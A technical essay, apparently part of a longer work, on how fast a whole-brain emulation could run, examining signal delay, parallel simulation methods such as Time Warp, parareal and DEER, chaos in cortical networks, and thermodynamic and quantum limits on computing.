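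Suppose that such a machine is s times as long as the brain in every direction. A spike takes ℓ/v to travel along an axon of length ℓ at speed v. In the machine, the corresponding signal covers a distance of sℓ and takes sℓ/c′. Dividing the first time by the second gives

speed factor ≤ (ℓ/v) / (sℓ/c′) = c′ / (s v)

The length of the connection cancels out, so the ceiling is the same for near and distant neurons. In a machine 100 times as long as a brain, or about 15 metres, the ceiling is about 33,000 times real time for axons that conduct at 60 m/s and about 17,000 for the fastest axons, which conduct at 120 m/s. It is about 570,000 at 3.5 m/s, the average that Lober and colleagues cite for connections between visual areas in macaques. The fastest axons that the emulation has to reproduce set the limit for the whole machine.

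The time that switches and software take to handle each signal also lowers the maximum speed-up. A spike takes 1.7 ms to travel 10 cm at 60 m/s. In the 15-metre machine, the signal crosses the corresponding 10 metres in 50 nanoseconds, which would allow a speed-up of 33,000, but adding one microsecond of handling time would cut that to about 1,600. The layout is also hard to build because brains are three-dimensional and computer halls are mostly flat, so some neighbouring pieces of tissue would be emulated far apart.

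For a 15 cm brain with 60 m/s axons, the formula means that the machine's length multiplied by its speed factor can't exceed 500 km. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than real time could occupy a machine up to 500 metres long, while one running a million times faster would have to fit into half a metre. How far engineers can shrink the machine depends largely on how they remove its heat.

One claim in online discussions of brain emulation is that a computer the size of the moon could still run a brain in real time. The argument is that a neuron takes about 5 ms to pass on a signal, and in that time light travels 1,500 km, roughly the moon's radius. This assumes that no connection spans more than half the machine's diameter. Light takes 5.8 ms to travel the moon's actual radius of 1,737 km in a vacuum and 8.7 ms in fibre, so the emulation could run at most at 0.86 times real time with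 signals in a vacuum, or 0.58 times in fibre.

With a brain's layout, the moon-sized machine would do worse on fast connections. It would be about 23 million times as long as a brain, which would limit it to 0.14 times real time with 60 m/s axons. It could keep up with real time only if no axon conducted faster than about 9 m/s. The claim is only slightly too optimistic, since a machine 500 km long could run in real time even with 60 m/s axons. Signal delay becomes an obstacle only at speeds well above real time.

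### Connections with almost no delay

Some neurons influence each other without spikes. Gap junctions are channels that join two touching cells and let electric current flow directly between them:

I = g (V₁ − V₂)

The current I depends on the difference between the two cells' voltages and on the conductance g of the junction. It flows continuously, with almost no delay. If two processors each simulate one of the cells, the delay d is practically zero, so the maximum speed is also practically zero.

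In practice, simulators accept a small error. They may exchange voltages once per time step, so the step takes the place of d. With steps of 0.025 ms and a message time of 100 nanoseconds between neighbouring chips, the speed factor could be at most 250. Alternatively, they may calculate the same short interval several times, exchanging better voltage estimates after each round until the results settle, which adds computation and messages.

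The same difficulty arises when several circuits emulate one neuron together, which Hanson considered as a way to exceed his top cheap speed. Current flows continuously between adjacent compartments of a neuron, so the circuits have no lookahead either. An active neuron's electric field also slightly shifts the voltage of nearby cells almost instantly.

Gap junctions join cells that touch, and electric fields weaken quickly with distance, so most of the cells that interact in these ways could be emulated on the same chip, where messages take nanoseconds. But gap junctions can link many cells into one network, and a large enough network won't fit on a chip. The simplest point-neuron models leave out both gap junctions and electric fields, so speed limits calculated from those models' delays may be too high for a more faithful emulation.

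### Running ahead and rolling back

The simulators described so far are conservative, meaning that each processor advances only as far as its input is certain to be complete. Most of this waiting turns out to be unnecessary. A neuron that fires once a second has a one in 10,000 chance of firing in any given 0.1 ms, but the other processors still have to wait for confirmation that it hasn't fired.

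In an optimistic simulation, each processor runs ahead without waiting and keeps copies of its earlier states. If a spike arrives late, the processor returns to a state from before the spike was due, adds the missing input and recalculates from there. If the recalculation removes a spike that the processor has already sent, it sends an anti-message to cancel that spike, and any processor that has already used the spike has to roll back too. Time Warp is the best-known method of this kind.

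In *Supercritical Speedup*, Jefferson and Reiher analyzed when optimistic simulation methods can run faster than conservative ones. They proved that no conservative method can finish a simulation in less time than its critical path, the chain of dependent events that takes longest to calculate. Standard Time Warp, an optimistic method, can't either, because rolling back an event also undoes everything that followed from it.

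Four other optimistic methods can beat the critical path. In one of them, a processor that has rolled back redoes its calculation before cancelling anything, and sends a correction only if the result has changed. If it hasn't, the work other processors did with the early result is still valid, and they may already have finished the next events. Jefferson and Reiher beat the critical path in two specially built simulations, but knew of no realistic simulation that had done so from beginning to end.

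Brains seem well suited to this method because, as the fly model illustrates, one late spike seldom decides whether a neuron fires. But a human neuron receives many spikes, and each late one requires some recalculation even if the result stays the same.

The amount of recalculation grows with speed. A message takes 1.5 microseconds to cross the 100-metre hall, or 1.5 ms of biological time at speed factor 1,000. A spike with a delay of 0.1 ms then arrives 14 time steps late. In the worst case, all of a neuron's inputs cross the hall with delays this short, and the processor repeats 14 steps for every 10 new ones. At speed factor 10,000, it repeats 149 for every 10. Longer delays and a sensible layout would reduce this work considerably.

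Even with rollback, when a distant spike determines whether a neuron fires, the machine can't get the correct result until the message arrives, unless it has predicted the spike. Optimistic simulation therefore avoids waiting for spikes that make no difference, but distance still limits how fast a chain of decisive spikes can run. An emulation with a body also has to wait before it acts, because it can't roll back a movement.

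In *Speculative Distributed Simulation of Very Large Spiking Neural Networks*, Pimpini and Piccione used Time Warp to simulate networks of millions of neurons. Pimpini argues for the method on grounds of accuracy in the thesis *Techniques for accurate and scalable simulation of spiking neural networks*. In the thesis's experiments, small errors accumulated in the traditional approach and made it drift substantially from the expected activity.

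A more recent program combines rollback with ordinary time steps. *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds an "optimistic asynchronous communication model" on an existing simulator, CORTEX. All processors synchronise once every 20 steps, or 2 ms of biological time, and run ahead freely in between. Longer intervals between synchronisations caused many more rollbacks without shortening the run time.

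Each spike is labelled with the time step at which it was fired, and adding the connection's delay gives the step at which it should take effect. If that step has already passed, OACM restores the receiving neuron to its state just before that step and recalculates up to the present. Other neurons on the same processor are unaffected, because OACM stores a separate history for each one. If the recalculation adds a spike, the program sends it, and if it removes one, the program sends an "anti-spike" that subtracts the false input. At the end of each window, the processors check that all messages have arrived and make any remaining corrections before continuing.

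With OACM, processors also write spikes directly into each other's memory, without first agreeing on a transfer, and combine small messages into larger ones. A message passes through at most one other processor before reaching its destination.

The main test used a model of the marmoset brain with 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses. OACM was up to 1.4 times as fast as CORTEX, with the largest gain on 116 nodes. On 174 nodes it was 22.6 times as fast as NEST, another widely used simulator. Much of that gap arose because NEST slowed down as nodes were added, from 72 seconds on 58 nodes to 295 seconds on 174. OACM's time fell only from 18 to 13 seconds over the same range, even with three times the hardware.

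OACM performed about the same as CORTEX on a much smaller model, which covered the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex. It was 1.1 times as fast on two nodes, but on more nodes messages arrived too late and caused more rollbacks. Feng, Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the gain on the marmoset model to less frequent synchronisation. They didn't test the rollback and the faster messaging separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

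The marmoset run covered 1.5 seconds of activity in 13 seconds, a speed factor of about 0.12. Each 0.1 ms step took 0.87 ms of wall-clock time, long enough for a signal to cross a 100-metre hall more than 1,700 times. The experiment shows that rollback can save waiting time on today's machines, but it ran far too slowly for distance to be the limit.

OACM can't yet simulate plasticity, which an emulation would need to learn. If synaptic weights changed with each spike, a rollback would have to restore them along with the neuron's voltage. The marmoset model has about 3,800 synapses per neuron, so storing the synapses' recent history could take far more memory than storing the neurons' history.

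## Theory of computing time steps in parallel

Even if every spike arrived instantly, an emulated brain would still have to work through its time steps in order. A neuron's voltage at the end of one step is the starting point for the next, and a neuron that fires now changes what thousands of others do shortly afterwards. In symbols,

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t))

The state s contains every voltage, every synaptic input and every spike in transit. The input from the senses is u, and f is the rule that advances the model by one step.

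Extra processors can share the work inside f, because neurons don't affect each other within a step. But they don't reduce the number of steps, so how quickly the machine can finish one step still limits the speed factor. The minimum delay allows the machine to compute each neuron for a few steps without new input from the others, but it still has to compute that neuron's steps in order. To go faster, the emulation has to cover more biological time in each step or compute many steps at once.

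### What sets the length of a time step

Most simulators that use fixed steps move each spike to the end of the step in which it occurred. Long steps can therefore make separate spikes simultaneous. In an example from *Bullet Trains* (Morrill, Pehle and Zador, 2026), a simulator with 1 ms steps moves spikes at 2.1 and 2.7 ms to 3 ms, so their order can't affect the neurons that receive them. *Reproducing Polychronization*, which re-examines an earlier network model that used 1 ms steps, warns that steps this long, ten times the usual length, can create false synchrony, which would affect how synapses learn.

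Long steps can also make the arithmetic unstable. The simplest way to advance an equation, Euler's method, assumes that the voltage keeps changing at its current rate for the whole step. For example, a neuron with a time constant of 20 ms and no input might start 10 mV above its resting voltage. After 10 ms its voltage should be 6.07 mV above rest, but one Euler step gives 5 mV. A 50 ms step overshoots to 15 mV below rest, the next step gives 22.5 mV above rest, and the error keeps growing. The method becomes unstable when the step exceeds twice the time constant, which for this neuron is 40 ms.

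Hodgkin-Huxley models have a much tighter limit on step length. They calculate the currents through the membrane's sodium and potassium channels, so a spike arises from the equations without a separate threshold rule. At the peak of a spike, so many channels are open that the voltage's time constant falls to about 0.03 ms, which makes Euler's method unstable with steps longer than about 0.06 ms. Mathematicians call equations stiff when a few fast processes force such short steps on the whole calculation.

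In *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation*, a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron gave wrong results with steps of 0.05 ms and roughly the right spike shape with steps of 0.03 ms. The full simulations used 0.005 ms. *Circuits and mechanisms for TMS-induced corticospinal waves* reduced the step of an older circuit model from 0.1 to 0.01 ms because longer simulations had become unstable. *An in silico cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic testbed* also used 0.01 ms, even though its solver was a type that stays stable at longer steps. If each step takes the machine the same time, going from 0.1 to 0.01 ms cuts the maximum speed factor to a tenth.

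Better numerical methods can partly offset this by allowing longer time steps. Tian and Zhou (2020), in *Exponential Time Differencing Algorithm for Pulse-Coupled Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks*, split each equation into a stiff linear part, which they solved exactly, and a remainder, which they approximated. They used this split only for the 3.5 ms after a neuron reached its threshold, and an ordinary method the rest of the time. In a network of 100 neurons, steps of up to 0.277 ms gave voltages as accurate as those from the ordinary method with steps of 0.01 ms.

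Simulators can also vary the step, shortening it when the voltage changes quickly. *NeuroML-DB* found that the number of steps a neuron model needs rises roughly in line with the number of spikes it fires. In a large network some neuron is always firing, so a variable step helps only if each neuron has its own. *Time step sensitivity in large scale compartmental models of the neocortex* (Crone, Boothe and colleagues, 2018) reports that modellers have to find a safe step by trial, and that a step chosen on a small network transfers poorly to a larger one.

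### Exact integration

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron avoids most of these problems because its equation is linear between spikes. If the input g is constant during a step of length Δ, the solution is

V(t+Δ) = V_rest + (V(t) − V_rest) e^(−Δ/τ) + g (1 − e^(−Δ/τ))

This formula is exact for any Δ. For the neuron in the earlier example, it computes the decay from 10 mV to 0.82 mV above rest in a single 50 ms step. In 1999, Stefan Rotter and Markus Diesmann showed how to treat such neurons, including synaptic input that fades exponentially, as linear systems. *Fully Spiking Neural Implementation of Lambda-Calculus Beta-Reduction via Biologically Documented Mechanisms* (2026) uses the formula to keep neurons with time constants from 2 to 300 ms stable in one network.

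With exact integration, spikes limit the length of a time step. The formula holds only until the next input spike arrives, so for an average human neuron a step can be only about ten times the usual 0.1 ms. The neuron may also fire during the step. *Perfect Detection of Spikes in the Linear Sub-threshold Dynamics of Point Neurons* (Krishnan, Porta Mana and colleagues, 2018) points out that a simulator can miss a spike when the voltage crosses the threshold and falls back between two checks. The paper's test works backwards from the threshold to find which starting states lead to a crossing.

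### Parareal

Parareal, which Jacques-Louis Lions, Yvon Maday and Gabriel Turinici introduced in 2001, computes distant stretches of time simultaneously. It divides the period into N slices and uses two solvers, an accurate one, F, and a cheap, rough one, G. First G runs through all the slices in order and gives a rough guess of the state at the start of each. Then N machines run F on all the slices at once, each starting from its guess. Finally G runs through the slices again, and the program corrects each result by the error G made there in the previous round:

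new U(n+1) = G(new U(n)) + F(old U(n)) − G(old U(n))

U(n) is the state at the start of slice n. The program repeats the parallel runs and the correction until the states stop changing.

In a small example, the neuron starts 10 mV above rest and each slice is 10 ms long. F, the exact solution, multiplies the voltage above rest by 0.607 in each slice, and G, a single Euler step, multiplies it by 0.5. The table gives this voltage in millivolts.

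| Round | 10 ms | 20 ms | 30 ms | 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough guess | 5.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| After 1 correction | 6.07 | 3.57 | 2.05 | 1.16 |
| After 2 corrections | 6.07 | 3.68 | 2.22 | 1.33 |
| After 3 corrections | 6.07 | 3.68 | 2.23 | 1.35 |
| Exact | 6.07 | 3.68 | 2.23 | 1.35 |

After two rounds the last value is within 2% of the exact one. Each machine has then run F twice, whereas a single machine would have run it four times in a row, so the speedup is at most two. For K rounds, *Mean-element Parareal* (2026), which applies the method to planetary orbits, gives the bound

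speedup ≤ min(N/K, 1/r)

where r is the cost of G relative to F. To gain more than a factor of three from 16 processor cores, the method has to finish in about four rounds with a rough solver that costs at most about 3% as much as the accurate one.

A poor rough solver doesn't make the final answer less accurate, but the method needs more rounds to reach it. After k rounds the first k slices are exact, so N rounds are always enough for N slices, though a run that needs all N saves no time, as *Error bound analysis of the stochastic parareal algorithm* (2022) notes. *Parallel-in-time integration of Kinematic Dynamos* (2019) puts the method's hardware efficiency at no more than 1/K, where K is the number of rounds, and at no more than a half in practice, because the program needs a second round to confirm that the first was right.

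For a brain, each of the N machines must be able to run the whole emulation. Making one emulation 100 times faster in five rounds would take at least 500 such machines, enough to run 500 copies at the original speed. It would also take a rough brain model that needs less than 1% as much computation as the full emulation, yet still predicts the state of every neuron well enough for the corrections to settle quickly. Averaging over groups of neurons would make a model quick to run, but it would discard the individual voltages that F needs to start from.

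### Newton's method and the parallel scan

Linear systems need no rough model, because a computer can combine their steps without the starting state. Suppose one step turns x into 0.5x + 1 and the next turns x into 0.5x + 3. Together they turn x into 0.25x + 3.5, which has the same form, so the computer can combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This procedure, called a parallel scan, combines 10,000 steps, or one second of brain activity, in 14 rounds, plus about as many again to recover the states in between.

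Combining nonlinear steps in this way generally produces a formula that gets more complicated with each step. In 1975, Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung showed that parallel processors can speed up linear recurrences, but in general can't do the same for recurrences built from rational functions of higher degree. For this reason, machine learning researchers long regarded nonlinear recurrent networks as inherently sequential.

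In 2023 two groups got around the obstacle with Newton's method, which solves a hard equation through a series of linear approximations. One group called its algorithm DEER and the other DeepPCR, but as Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, explains, they are the same method. It starts with a guess at the state in every time step, which can be as crude as all zeros. For each step, it computes what f would produce from the guessed state before it, and how that result would change if the guess changed slightly. This gives a linear system:

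new s(t+1) = f(old s(t)) + A(t) × (new s(t) − old s(t))

The Jacobian, A(t), is a table of how much each number in the state affects each number in the next state. A parallel scan solves the linear system for all steps at once. The solution becomes the new guess, and the process repeats. If f is linear, one iteration gives the exact answer. The equation closely resembles parareal's, and mathematicians have interpreted parareal as a version of Newton's method in which the rough solver replaces the Jacobian.

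For a state of D numbers and T time steps, the Jacobians need memory proportional to TD², and the scan takes work proportional to TD³. With just one number for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, a full Jacobian has 7 × 10²¹ entries, or about 30 billion terabytes for a single time step. A machine that does 10¹⁸ multiplications a second would take about 20 million years to multiply two of them. Most entries start out as zero, since most neurons aren't connected, but many of these zeros fill in as the Jacobians are multiplied together. The product of many Jacobians has a nonzero entry wherever one neuron can influence another through a chain of synapses, and a few synapses are enough to link much of the brain.

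*Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) introduced quasi-DEER, a version of DEER that keeps only the Jacobian's diagonal, which holds each number's effect on its own next value. Memory and work then grow only in proportion to TD. One second of activity would need about 3.4 petabytes at four bytes per neuron per step, which a large supercomputer could hold. But the diagonal leaves out neurons' effects on each other. Those enter only when the program recalculates f, so each iteration carries the effect of a corrected spike across just one synapse, and a chain of 100 decisive spikes takes about 100 iterations to settle.

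These methods work well on suitable problems. *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length* (2025) used them to speed up a common form of statistical sampling about tenfold. Danieli and colleagues used Newton iterations to train a nonlinear recurrent language model with 7 billion parameters. They limited the size of its weights, which kept the network stable and the number of iterations small. An emulation has to take its weights from the brain, so its designers could not limit them in this way.

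### Why chaos defeats these methods

Gonzalez's thesis describes a proof that DEER and quasi-DEER always reach the right answer within T iterations. That is no faster than taking the T steps in order, so the question is how many iterations they need in practice. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, tied the answer to the system's largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance apart, the gap between them after time t is roughly

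gap(t) ≈ gap(0) × e^(λt)

The system is predictable when λ is negative, because small differences die out, and chaotic when λ is positive, because they grow exponentially. In a predictable system, a wrong guess about one moment hardly affects the distant future, so the program can correct distant stretches of time almost independently. Under suitable conditions, the total running time grows only as (log T)². In a chaotic system, a tiny error early on makes everything after it wrong, even if each later step follows correctly from the one before.

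Experiments on small recurrent networks showed a sharp rise in the number of iterations where λ changes sign. On an H100 graphics processor, DEER was about ten times faster than ordinary step-by-step calculation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones. Gonzalez and colleagues also ran nine standard chaotic systems for 30,000 steps each. Six needed more than 29,000 iterations, and one of these, the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection, needed all 30,000. They then tested "observers" of the same systems, which are models continually corrected using measurements from the original system. The observers needed 2 to 14 iterations.

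Several lines of evidence suggest that the cortex is chaotic. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the whisker-touch area of the cortex in living rats and found that one extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those spikes had a similar effect, the disturbance would spread through the local network very quickly.

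Models support the same conclusion, with exceptions. Most of them are "balanced" networks, in which excitation and inhibition nearly cancel and neurons fire irregularly, as they do in the cortex. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) describes such networks as strongly chaotic when they fire without outside input. Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, found chaos in networks of theta neurons, a neuron model that includes the upswing of a spike. But *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?* (2013) cites purely inhibitory networks that fire irregularly yet have a negative Lyapunov exponent.

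A negative Lyapunov exponent isn't enough to make a spiking network easy to parallelise. In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) studied inhibitory networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons whose exponents were all negative, apart from one that is always zero. Very small changes in voltage died out, but removing a single spike put the network on a completely different course within milliseconds. With 1,000 inputs per neuron and an average of 10 spikes a second, the difference grew by a factor of e about every 0.11 ms, or roughly once per time step. They picture each stable course as running through a narrow tube, which narrows further as the network grows. A solver that starts with even one spike wrong is probably outside the tube, where the negative exponent no longer makes errors shrink.

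How chaotic a network is also depends on how abruptly its neurons begin to fire. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, varied this onset in models that included a cortical column of 77,169 neurons and about 285 million synapses. As the onset became sharper, chaos first increased and then weakened. It disappeared in some inhibitory networks, but networks with strong enough excitation stayed chaotic however sharp the onset was. Engelken and colleagues think real cortical neurons produce "sparse chaos", long periods of near stability with short bursts of intense instability. A solver might compute the quiet periods in a few iterations and the bursts step by step. In a whole brain, though, some region would probably be in a burst at almost any moment.

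The strongest evidence against pervasive chaos comes from neurons that closely follow sensory input. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice using their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came within short windows after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible. These neurons may behave somewhat like the observers, with outside input keeping small errors from growing. If so, a solver could handle them quickly, provided it already had the input.

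By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, an emulation also doesn't have to follow one exact course, so a solver could perhaps stop once the errors in its individual steps were smaller than the brain's own noise, even if the whole course differed from the step-by-step result. How many iterations this would save is an open question. Before stopping, the solver would have to remove every error that adds or removes a spike, because such errors aren't small.

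A more general argument also makes it doubtful that any algorithm can skip most of the steps. A network of threshold neurons can simulate any circuit of logic gates. A method that could greatly shorten the calculation for every such network could therefore do the same for every efficient sequential program, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. Brains might be easier to speed up than the worst networks, but nobody has shown that they are.

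### Spikes and resets

Newton's method relies on small changes having small effects, which fails at the threshold of a point neuron. In the fly model, a neuron at −45.1 mV stays near that voltage, while one at −44.9 mV fires and drops to −52 mV. The method would use the slope at −45.1 mV to predict that the two outcomes differ by 0.2 mV, but they actually differ by about 7 mV and a spike. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons have no such jump, but their voltage changes so steeply during a spike that a linear approximation holds only over a very small range.

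Engineers who train spiking networks for AI have the same problem, and many change the neuron to avoid it. *FidLIF* (2026) lists methods that remove the reset, estimate it or make firing random. Without a reset, an integrate-and-fire neuron is linear, so a single matrix multiplication gives its voltage at every step. *Efficient Parallel Training Methods for Spiking Neural Networks with Constant Time Complexity* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reset and solves all the time steps together, usually in three iterations. But Morrill and colleagues point out that this method replaces the abrupt spike with a smooth curve during the calculation. A network can learn to work with the altered neurons during training, but an emulation has to reproduce neurons that already exist.

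Morrill and colleagues kept the exact reset. Their program takes a batch of incoming spikes, for example 128, and uses a parallel scan to calculate the neuron's state after each one, assuming the neuron doesn't fire. It then uses a quick formula to check every gap between inputs for a threshold crossing. If the neuron did fire, the program finds the exact moment, resets the voltage, discards the states calculated after that point and starts a new batch from there. This was up to 44 times faster than processing the spikes one at a time.

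The method needs a queue of incoming spikes whose times are already known. In an emulated brain, the machine is still simulating the neurons that send those spikes, so the queue is complete only as far ahead as the shortest delay on the receiving neuron's inputs, which may be a millisecond or less. At about one spike per millisecond, a batch of 128 spikes spans about 128 ms, but the complete part of the queue may contain only one spike or none.

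### Input from outside the emulation

All these methods also need the sensory input u(t) for every time step before they start. AI training data meet this condition because they are already recorded in full. *Multiplication-Free Parallelizable Spiking Neurons with Efficient Spatio-Temporal Dynamics* (2025) notes that the fully parallel neuron without a reset can produce output only after receiving its entire input sequence. An emulation could meet this condition while thinking with its eyes closed or listening to a recorded lecture that it can't pause.

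In a conversation, the other person's reply depends on what the emulation says, which depends on all the time steps before it. A solver could guess the reply and compute ahead, but it would have to discard the work if the guess was wrong, and even a slightly different tone of voice could change which neurons fire. If the other speaker is also an emulation, or the surroundings are simulated, a computer could in principle solve both sides together as one larger system. With a living person, it can compute in parallel only up to the next moment when that person might say or do something.

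## Thermodynamic and quantum limits on computing speed

Even a machine that overcame the problems of distance and sequence would need energy to run. Thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of heat that erasing information must release, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a physical system to change from one state to another. Both limits apply to every computer.

### The heat from erasing a bit

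In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat when it erases information. The minimum per bit is

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Setting a bit to 0, whatever it held before, turns two possible states into one. The laws of physics never merge two states of a closed system, so the difference between them must be preserved elsewhere, usually as heat, the random motion of nearby molecules. An AND gate also erases information, because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0, but a NOT gate erases none, because its input can always be recovered from its output.

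Suppose that a brain handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second and that a computer emulating it erases 100 bits for each one. In real time the computer erases 10¹⁶ bits a second, and by Landauer's limit it must give off at least 0.00003 watts of heat. At a million times real time the minimum is 29 watts, a little more than a living brain uses, so the limit would not prevent an emulation this simple from running that fast.

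The formula gives the heat released when a bit is erased slowly. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues stored a bit in the position of a glass bead held by laser light, and the heat came close to the limit only when the erasure took tens of seconds. Real computers run far from thermal equilibrium, so *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* treats the count of erased bits as only part of the energy cost of computing.

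### More detailed emulations

The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the brain's capacity would need more than 10 terawatts. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) replied that assuming a number of operations and then calculating their energy "will give you any answer you want". The minimum heat for an emulation likewise depends on the level of detail assumed.

Sandberg's example is a brain model that treats every synapse as a separate Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, each of which takes 1.2 million arithmetic operations per second of activity. He calculated that the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase 16.6 bits per operation. But he used too low a value for Landauer's limit at body temperature, and the correct value, 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, allows only about seven. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers in a conventional circuit erases about 512 bits, according to figures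 Carlsmith cites, because the circuit also discards its intermediate results. An ordinary digital computer could therefore never run this model in real time on 20 watts.

With 100 trillion synapses and 512 bits per operation, the minimum power is about 180 watts in real time and 180 megawatts at a million times real time. The operation count assumes time steps of 0.1 ms. Steps of 0.01 ms would raise the minimum at the faster speed to 1.8 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor generates.

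At that speed, signal delay would also limit the machine to about half a metre across. A sphere that size would have to reach about 8,000 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to radiate 180 megawatts, so a coolant would have to carry the heat to a much larger radiator. Running the computer cold reduces the heat per bit, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as this saves.

### How many bits a synaptic event must erase

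The figure of 100 bits per synaptic event is an assumption, and published estimates differ widely. The lowest comes from Monteforte and Wolf's finding that chaotic networks of theta neurons lose about one bit of information per neuron per spike, which Sandberg applied to the whole brain. Since each spike reaches a thousand or more synapses, that is at most about a thousandth of a bit per synaptic event. Sandberg calls the resulting lower bound very weak. Jared Kaplan, a physicist whom Carlsmith consulted, expects computing systems in general to erase roughly one bit per operation.

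Jacob Cannell arrives at a much higher energy requirement in *Brain Efficiency*. He treats a synaptic event as an analogue multiplication with about 8 bits of precision. Because thermal noise makes a single charge carrier unreliable, he estimates that this precision takes about 100,000 carriers at 0.1 electronvolts each, which is enough energy to erase about 560,000 bits at Landauer's minimum. Cannell concludes that the brain is close to the limit, and that a brain-like machine using 10 watts at 1 kHz would use 10 megawatts at 1 GHz.

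A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, points out that the calculation need not be analogue. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits. The reply adds that a computer can in principle recover the energy it uses to hold a bit reliably, and that there is no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

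The reply is right about thermodynamics. Cannell's number is an engineering estimate for one kind of machine, but it may still be the better guide to what somebody could build.

| Assumption | Minimum heat in real time | Minimum heat at a million times real time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per neuron per spike (Sandberg) | 0.3 billionths of a watt | 0.0003 watts |
| 16 bits per synaptic event | 0.000005 watts | 5 watts |
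| 100 bits per synaptic event | 0.00003 watts | 29 watts |
| 10,000 electronvolts per synaptic event (Cannell) | 0.16 watts | 160 kilowatts |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model at every synapse, 512 bits per operation | 180 watts | 180 megawatts |

In principle, the simplest synaptic event needs no erasure. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, an earlier paper by Sandberg (1999), notes that an addition is reversible if the computer keeps one of the two numbers. When a spike arrives, the computer adds a stored weight to a neuron's input, and it could undo this by subtracting the same weight. The unavoidable losses come from other parts of the model, such as the reset after a spike, which sets different voltages to the same value.

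### Reversible computing

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing its working. It records every intermediate result, copies the answer, and then runs backwards, which clears the record step by step. An emulation could run forward for a second of biological time, copy its final state and run back to the start. It would then have to erase one old state per second of biological time instead of bits in every time step.

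The method needs extra memory for the record. Running backwards takes as long as running forwards, so a single machine would spend half its time going back. A second machine could continue the computation from the copy in the meantime.

Saving the heat also requires circuits that recover their energy. An ordinary circuit turns ½CV² into heat each time it charges a wire, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. A circuit that raises the voltage gradually, over a time t, loses only about

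E = (RC / t) × CV²

where R is the resistance, and can return the rest to the power supply. The formula holds when t is much longer than RC. If RC is one picosecond (a trillionth of a second), charging over a nanosecond loses a 500th as much as an ordinary circuit does, while charging over 10 picoseconds loses a fifth as much.

Reversible hardware saves less energy as the emulation speeds up. Running the same reversible circuits 100 times faster makes each operation lose 100 times as much energy, and there are 100 times as many operations per second, so the power rises 10,000-fold. In an ordinary circuit at a fixed voltage, it rises only 100-fold. Extra hardware can let each circuit run more slowly, but this no longer works once every neuron has its own circuits and the sequence of operations within a step limits the speed. Reversible hardware therefore suits many slow copies of an emulation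 better than one fast one. Michael Frank, a reversible computing specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, told Carlsmith that this tradeoff between heat and speed was the field's biggest current challenge.

Some erasure would remain in any case. Sandberg points out that correcting an error turns several wrong states into one right state. Higher energy barriers in memory reduce thermal errors, but cosmic rays and faults still cause some errors. An emulation also takes in information from its surroundings, and it can't get rid of that information by running the outside world backwards.

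### The minimum time for an operation

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a minimum time to reach a fully distinguishable state:

t ≥ h / 4E

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so each joule allows at most about 6 × 10³³ flips a second. The energy has to be present in the system, but it doesn't have to turn into heat.

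The quantum limit requires only 1.7 × 10⁻²² joules for a one-picosecond operation, which is less than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit at room temperature. The quantum requirement exceeds Landauer's minimum only for operations shorter than about 0.06 picoseconds. If each 0.1 ms step of simulated time takes 50 sequential operations, an emulation would reach that point at about 30 million times real time.

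Ordinary matter sets a limit not far above this. Sandberg notes that switching more than 10¹⁵ times a second takes more energy than the chemical bonds in a molecular computer can withstand. With the same 50 operations per step and no distance for signals to travel, the maximum speed factor would be two billion.

The best-known figures of this type are for one kilogram of matter. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined E = mc² with the quantum relation between energy and frequency to get about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd instead used the Margolus-Levitin bound and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure.

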